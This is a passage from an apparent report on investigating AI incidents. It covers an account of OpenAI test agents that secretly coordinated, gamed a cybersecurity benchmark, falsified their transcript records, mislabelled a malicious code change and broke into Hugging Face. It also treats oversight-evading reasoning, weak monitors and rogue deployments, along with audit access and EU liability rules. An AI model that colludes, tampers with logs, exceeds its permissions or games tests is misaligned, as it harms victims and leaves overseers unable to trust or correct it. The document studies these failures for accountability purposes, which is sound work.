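In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

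OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how they checked it. The investigation used most of the methods in the preceding sections, on far more material than one purchasing run produces, but included no replays of the main model.

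### Terms of the inquiry

Shortly before the inquiry began, METR had urged AI companies to investigate their most serious incidents, ideally through independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
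4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh question. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded any judgement of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation.

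The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

### Getting the right transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents whose contribution looked harmless.

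On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete their set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, and 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of the 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

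Wijk and colleagues reported this gap in their second draft, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a larger set. It contained all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the two models involved that fell within the dates in question and mentioned the message board's location. Together with the earlier transcripts, this made about 1,300.

The larger set changed some of the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also found falsified records that an earlier search for deception had missed.

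The investigators also had to process the copy of the message board. Most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Treating each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

### Estimating what was missing

On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues repeated the tracing test with 100 random messages of all kinds:

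| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a sample of 100 messages. The 95% interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages with a known author, and 86% to 97% for the share with a known action.

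Some transcripts had gaps because the agent's computer had reverted to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the record. The investigators estimated from the timing of these resets that 3% to 4% of activity was lost, which roughly fits the tracing result. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because the calculation first gave 7.5% and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it.

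Tracing messages from the main board can't show how much the agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal service. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. They also searched the transcripts for communication outside the service and judged it to be a small share of the total.

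The copy of the board may also have been altered. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored the board, and OpenAI did not make the copy until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, but had no transcripts from those last days. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had later changed the messages posted by then.

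About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare the transcripts with.

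### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then assumed that the messages between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time *t*₀ and, *n* messages later, the time *t*ₙ, the estimated time of message *k* is

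*t*ₖ = *t*₀ + (*k* / *n*) × (*t*ₙ − *t*₀)

Suppose an agent saw the time as 10:00 and, 60 messages later, as 10:30. The formula puts the 20th message at 10:10. But if a single later command took 15 of those 30 minutes, the 20th message came at about 10:05.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

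This is accurate enough to establish the day, and usually the hour, when the agents turned to Hugging Face. It is less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first if they acted minutes apart. One estimate placed an act of tampering before the message board existed, and the investigators believe that estimate is wrong.

### AI analysts from the same model family

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them.

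Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents traced the messages, searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read selected passages and many of the messages, but had no time to study the results of some searches.

The investigators had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the evidence, even though the same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. An internal research model had powered about 95%.

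The AI analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. Results also depended on how strictly the analysts applied a definition. One search suggested that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches had suggested around 50%.

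The AI analysts were also too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the summary, and it replied that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

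Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that their report may therefore understate deception and overstate how skilled and well coordinated the agents were. They noticed no deliberate lying by the analysts but are not confident they would have detected it.

This matters most for claims that something rarely or never happened, because the investigators could check only what the analysts flagged. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples. No agent in those examples alerted anyone. The analysts may have missed other examples.

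The finding that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people has the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples. Having people and a model from another developer read a random sample of unflagged passages would help show how many the searches missed.

Using AI analysts was still reasonable, because no team of people could have read this much material in six days. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Their conclusions are strongest where they traced a message to its author or checked a quotation in context.

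### Comparison with OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It had drawn on the outside investigators' work, whereas they had not seen its report and had not agreed to check it. The two accounts differ in several ways:

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | May to late July |
| Main reason for attacking Hugging Face | To learn how the test's scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
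| Falsified records | In at least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Origins in training | Outside the agreed questions | Training had rewarded similar behaviour |

The investigators' explanation of the motive is more convincing. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, so they had little reason to steal them. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack as part of an attempt to cover up the cheating. Some agents may still have wanted solutions, since Wijk and colleagues found various motives.

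The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI supplied the 96 transcripts, and the investigators regarded them as the real record of what the agents did. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or it may not have recognised these cases as successful tampering. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

Both accounts agree that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

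(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The association is strong, but it doesn't show how much impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour. An agent with an impossible task also keeps working longer, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI reports that agents allowed more reasoning joined the board more often.

Replays could help separate these explanations, for example by testing the same model on solvable and impossible tasks with equal allowances. The investigators could not run any because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access it either.

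In a related experiment after the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, first with the simple instructions it uses for research and then with the instructions and scaffold of its coding product. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the instructions or the scaffold made a large difference, but it doesn't show which, and the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account.

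Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues say that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended method of attack, but a reader can't judge the wording from their summary.

OpenAI's report covers training, which the outside inquiry did not. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use. Their unauthorised communication became more serious but not more frequent. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded such behaviour. If correct, these findings would explain a good deal, but outsiders have had no comparable chance to test them.

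Both reports rely mainly on OpenAI's records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hugging Face's records are more useful for checking the findings because Hugging Face was the victim and kept them separately. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. OpenAI also found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

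### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics' first objection is to the scope, and OpenAI's own report shows how much the scope mattered. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and made changes. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

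These decisions fall within the agreed dates, but the investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards. They therefore could not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier, which is a central question for accountability. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The end date also affected the findings. Wijk and colleagues said they never saw the agents succeed in one particular scheme for fooling the test. Cotra, one of the three investigators, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that, according to OpenAI's timeline, other agents appear to have found the earlier messages and completed the scheme on 19 July. The investigators' statement was correct for the period they examined, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the scheme had failed for good.

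The second objection is that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

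Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit that this influenced their judgement during drafting and editing. The critics see this as the main problem, because investigators who need a company's goodwill to gain access next time have a reason to soften their criticism, even if the company never asks them to.

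Companies usually defend such limits by pointing to trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, replies that safety experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

In the investigators' defence, OpenAI widened their access twice, gave them unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. The investigators stand by their substantive claims, and the tracing tests support what they say about the completeness of the data. The data first covered roughly 30% of the attack-related activity, and later a bit over 90% of all activity on the board. Their earlier drafts also said plainly that the data were too thin for confident conclusions.

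The extra data addresses the complaint about missing transcripts better than the complaint about scope, because the seven questions and the dates stayed the same. OpenAI also decided when to provide the data. The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first accepted that offer because, it said, collecting everything would take much longer. It supplied the larger set about two weeks later.

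One of the excluded questions came up again in September, when Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed a similar incident from earlier in the year. Its agents had turned a German-language site for programmers into a message board for sharing ways to cheat. According to The Next Web, OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered it in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They traced more than 15,000 edits to the agents without access to OpenAI's systems.

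## Deciding how much access an auditor needs

The company in the purchasing example can use the invoice and the bank's record to prove that it overpaid for the gloves. Someone has to run the agent to find out whether it would overpay again. If the model tends to misread units, finding out why requires examining how the developer trained it. Wider access is also riskier for whoever grants it. A leaked transcript might expose a few suppliers' prices, but leaked weights would expose the whole model. It makes sense for an auditor to decide which question to answer first and then ask for the access it requires.

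### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What it can show about the purchasing run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the model | Whether the current version misreads prices "per box" in similar tasks | What happened in this run |
| Transcripts | The agent had "per box" in view, wrote "per unit" and paid 6,000 dollars | Whether a correct note would have prevented the payment |
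| Written reasoning | The agent explained the mismatch as a deposit | Whether that explanation led to the approval |
| Rerunning the exact version | How often the mistake recurs, and whether correcting the note prevents the overpayment | Why the model is prone to the mistake |
| Staff interviews | Why nobody set a payment limit, and which records exist | Whether the staff remember correctly and are being candid |
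| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded finishing a task over checking it | Whether that reward caused the mistake |
| Internals | Signs that the model had registered the mismatch before it mentioned a deposit | Whether anyone should have prevented the payment |

An auditor can have some kinds of access without others. The Hugging Face investigators had more than a thousand transcripts but could not run the main model. Anyone with a customer account can run a public model, even if they have seen no transcripts of the incident.

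Public use of a model is the least useful kind of access for explaining an incident inside its developer. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the facts support it here, since roughly 95% of the agents' activity came from a model that the public could not use.

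### The case for looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access covers the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Training records and staff interviews therefore go beyond black-box access as they define it, although neither requires reading the model's internals.

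One of their arguments is that an auditor can't try every input. Suppose a model misbehaves in response to only one prompt in a million. The probability that 10,000 random prompts include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that cause failures. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further, which sometimes restores abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Explanations based on outputs alone are less reliable, because different internal processes can produce the same output.

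Developers worry that outsiders with white-box access could leak or steal the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tools through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work on the developer's premises under legal obligations.

This argument is strongest for audits that try to predict what a model might do. After an incident, the investigator usually doesn't have to search for a harmful input, because the record contains it. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own records were enough to show that OpenAI's agents had broken in, and the bank's ledger is enough to show the overpayment.

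It is much harder to establish why a model was disposed to act as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action doesn't prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intentions, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour further have mostly found benign explanations. Outside evidence can rule out some of these explanations. In the AISI incident, replays showed that mistaken identity probably wasn't the main cause of Mythos 5's attack. The researchers suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they had only indirect evidence for this.

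Access to internals wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. Suppose a probe of the purchasing model's activations detected the mismatch at step 74. It might be responding to the figures 600 and 6,000 in the text, even if the mismatch played no part in the decision. To find out, the auditor would have to alter those activations and see whether the approval changed, the same logic as a replay.

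Some parties need to know why an agent failed more than others do. The company can prevent another overpayment with a rule that blocks payment when the totals differ, whatever caused the model's mistake. The developer has more reason to seek a deeper explanation, because the same weakness could affect every other customer.

### How far to trust written reasoning

An auditor without access to a model's internals can look to its written reasoning for why it acted, but the value of that reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share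 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what this does to an investigation, suppose that a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and never mentions one that it didn't take. At the lower figure, the probability that a run with no mention of a shortcut nevertheless contains one is

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

At the higher figure it is 3.9%, about three times as much, and the transcripts would look just as clean. So before treating clean transcripts as reassuring, an auditor has to find out whether any reward or penalty in training affected the written reasoning. The auditor can learn this only from the developer's staff or training records. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning.

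What a model writes can still be good evidence if its actions are consistent with it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote that the scorer would fail them for cheating, and they used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen the answer to its task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks. These warnings make the stated motive more credible, because an agent that had made up the worry as an excuse would have had little reason to warn others.

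### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to try to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones.

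The proposal has two groups of questions. Those about scope cover which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. They also cover how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances. The questions about root cause cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the causes.

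METR asks for access to match:

- **Complete transcripts or environments**, so that investigators can reconstruct the incident.
- **Staff interviews.**
- **The ability to run every model involved**, to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations.
- **Searches of the training data**, in which a language model follows written instructions to find similar incidents and count them.

An auditor could answer most of the questions about scope with transcripts and interviews. They would need new runs to find out whether the agent would have gone further, because the existing records only cover what it did. The root cause is harder still to establish, because a count of similar incidents in training doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from them.

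For the most thorough investigations, METR therefore adds ablation experiments, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The developer could train one copy of a model with the suspect data and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each misbehaves. This is the training equivalent of a replay test and has to be repeated for the same reason. Retraining a leading model several times would cost far more than replaying an agent, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of training, and the result might not hold for the original model.

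METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face inquiry was narrower, since its terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Starting with a narrow investigation is sensible if the developer keeps the model and its training data usable for a second stage.

### The Frontier Risk Report and its 44 incidents

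METR had already tested how much access developers would agree to without an incident to prompt them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them.

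METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Part of the evidence came from a METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists what he found, including overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored, and monitors that were trivial to fool. An outsider who could only query the public model could not have discovered the unmonitored jobs.

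The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, making up results or hiding what they had done. METR (2026) explains in a June progress report that these came from public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. The incidents show that more than one developer's agents behave this way, but not how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds would also look worse than one that does neither.

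The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had done so. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

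### The agreements of autumn 2026

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees also received company equipment and a workspace.

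A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Access |
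|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
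| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and many transcripts |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx is one of the two outsiders who uncovered the agents' use of the German programmers' site. She says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards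 yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These limits would matter a great deal after an incident. For example, an assessor with every transcript but no internal messages might be unable to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped its cybersecurity tests in early July, because that depends partly on what its staff knew and told one another at the time.

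**Redaction.** Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took more than eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

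METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The redactions therefore didn't prevent an unwelcome conclusion, but they left readers with little way to check it, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

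OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule in the Hugging Face inquiry would have kept the findings about the main model from the public. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is not an outside body.

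OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit. But after an incident has already harmed someone, a long delay leaves other customers exposed and gives the people affected less time to secure records that companies routinely delete. Setting a maximum delay and privately warning those at risk immediately would reduce both problems.

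METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both accept free computing. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can do without developers' fees. It still depends on developers for access, and says this dependence influenced how it designed the Frontier Risk Report.

Goodfire is closer to the company it assesses. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's access to a model's internals could still help explain why the model misbehaved, but an outsider would want someone else to check the conclusions.

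All these agreements are voluntary. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident, and that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI approves or declines. If OpenAI declines one, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and the board's safety committee, but it can't compel OpenAI to grant access.

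## Using the evidence to hold someone responsible

An assessor who works at a developer's invitation can publish a finding but can't make anyone repay a loss or change a product. A court or a regulator sometimes can, but not on the strength of "step 31 caused the overpayment", because the agent that took step 31 has no money and no legal duties. A claim against a company or a person needs four more things:

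- a duty, which can come from a contract, a statute or the general obligation to take reasonable care
- a breach of that duty
- a causal link between the breach and the loss
- a body with the power to act, such as a court, a regulator or an employer

The replays of step 31 don't settle the third item, because they only compared a wrong note with a correct one. A claim against the scaffold's vendor depends on what would have happened if the scaffold had blocked payment when the totals differed, and a complaint about the company's own controls depends on what would have happened with a payment limit. An investigator can test both by replaying the run with each safeguard switched on. The block would probably have saved the 5,400 dollars even with the wrong note in place, so the vendor's omission may be easier to connect with the loss than the model's misreading.

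### Who answers for the glove payment?

The company should start with the supplier, which has 5,400 dollars that nobody owed it. Most legal systems let someone who overpays by mistake ask for the money back. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company has to look at the parties that contributed to the mistake:

| Party | Possible duty | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply a model that performs as described, and disclose known weaknesses | How often the exact version misreads units, the developer's documentation and its own test results |
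| Scaffold vendor | Pass tool outputs to the model intact, and provide the checks it advertised | The model's input at step 31, the scaffold's code, the contract and the sales material |
| The company | Limit what the agent can pay without approval, and check its work | Permission records, the reasons for setting no limit, and any earlier overpayments |
| The employee who let the agent pay without approval | Follow the company's rules on delegating payments | Those rules, what the vendor told the employee, and who else agreed |

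One misread price is weak evidence against the developer, since developers don't sell language models as error-free. The case would be stronger if the model misread such prices most of the time and the developer knew but didn't disclose it. The case against the vendor is strongest if "per box" is missing from the model's input, because that would mean the vendor's software removed the words. There would also be a case against the vendor if it had sold the product as a tool that checks invoices, since the agent approved a payment ten times the invoice total.

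The company is the victim, but it is also partly at fault because it allowed software to send $6,000 without anyone's approval. Many courts would reduce its compensation for that.

No employee approved individual payments in this run. If one had clicked "approve" on a list of all 40, the important evidence would be what the screen displayed and how long the employee had to read it. If the list showed the $6,000 payment but not the $600 invoice total, the employee would have had no fair chance to catch the error. The company and the vendor would both find it convenient to blame that employee, so an investigator should save a copy of the approval screen before anyone redesigns it.

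On these facts, the company should bear the loss first, because it could have prevented the loss most cheaply. It has a reasonable claim to recover part of it from the vendor if the vendor promised a check that the scaffold didn't perform.

### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and incidents

The AI Act has detailed rules on logging, but most of them don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

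| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers must do the same, and monitor the system in use | The same dates |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier date in 2027 applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later one applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union also exempted most high-risk systems on the market by those dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

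Article 73 was not postponed, so the duty to report is formally in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the duty may apply to few systems until December 2027.

Paying supplier invoices isn't a listed use, so the purchasing agent would probably fall outside all four articles. For systems they do cover, the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A company could plausibly comply without storing the exact text its model received. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) reproduces the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which would be long enough to investigate an error that shows up in a supplier's quarterly statement, but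 not one that an annual audit finds.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is better suited to investigations. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most disruptive incidents, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This notice would help preserve the version an investigator needs for replays.

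The Digital Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office powers that no voluntary assessor has. The office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to retain data or provide access to its systems. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. They would apply to a developer's own agent but not to the purchasing agent, which combines a vendor's scaffold with another company's model. National authorities supervise most systems built that way.

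Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. That duty doesn't depend on the postponed high-risk rules.

### Suing for compensation in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so nobody can bring a claim under it yet. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

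The company could not use it for the gloves, because only natural persons can claim and overpaying is not a covered loss. It covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, and it largely excludes property and data used for work. If a family buys an agent to tidy their computer and the agent deletes the only copies of the family's photographs, they could sue the vendor as the agent's manufacturer. They could also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component, if the model made the agent defective. The terms of use can't exclude this liability.

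The family would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, while the vendor held the transcript. The directive deals with this in stages:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the empty folder and the agent's closing message.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can require the vendor to present this in an understandable form, which matters when a log runs to millions of words.
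3. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
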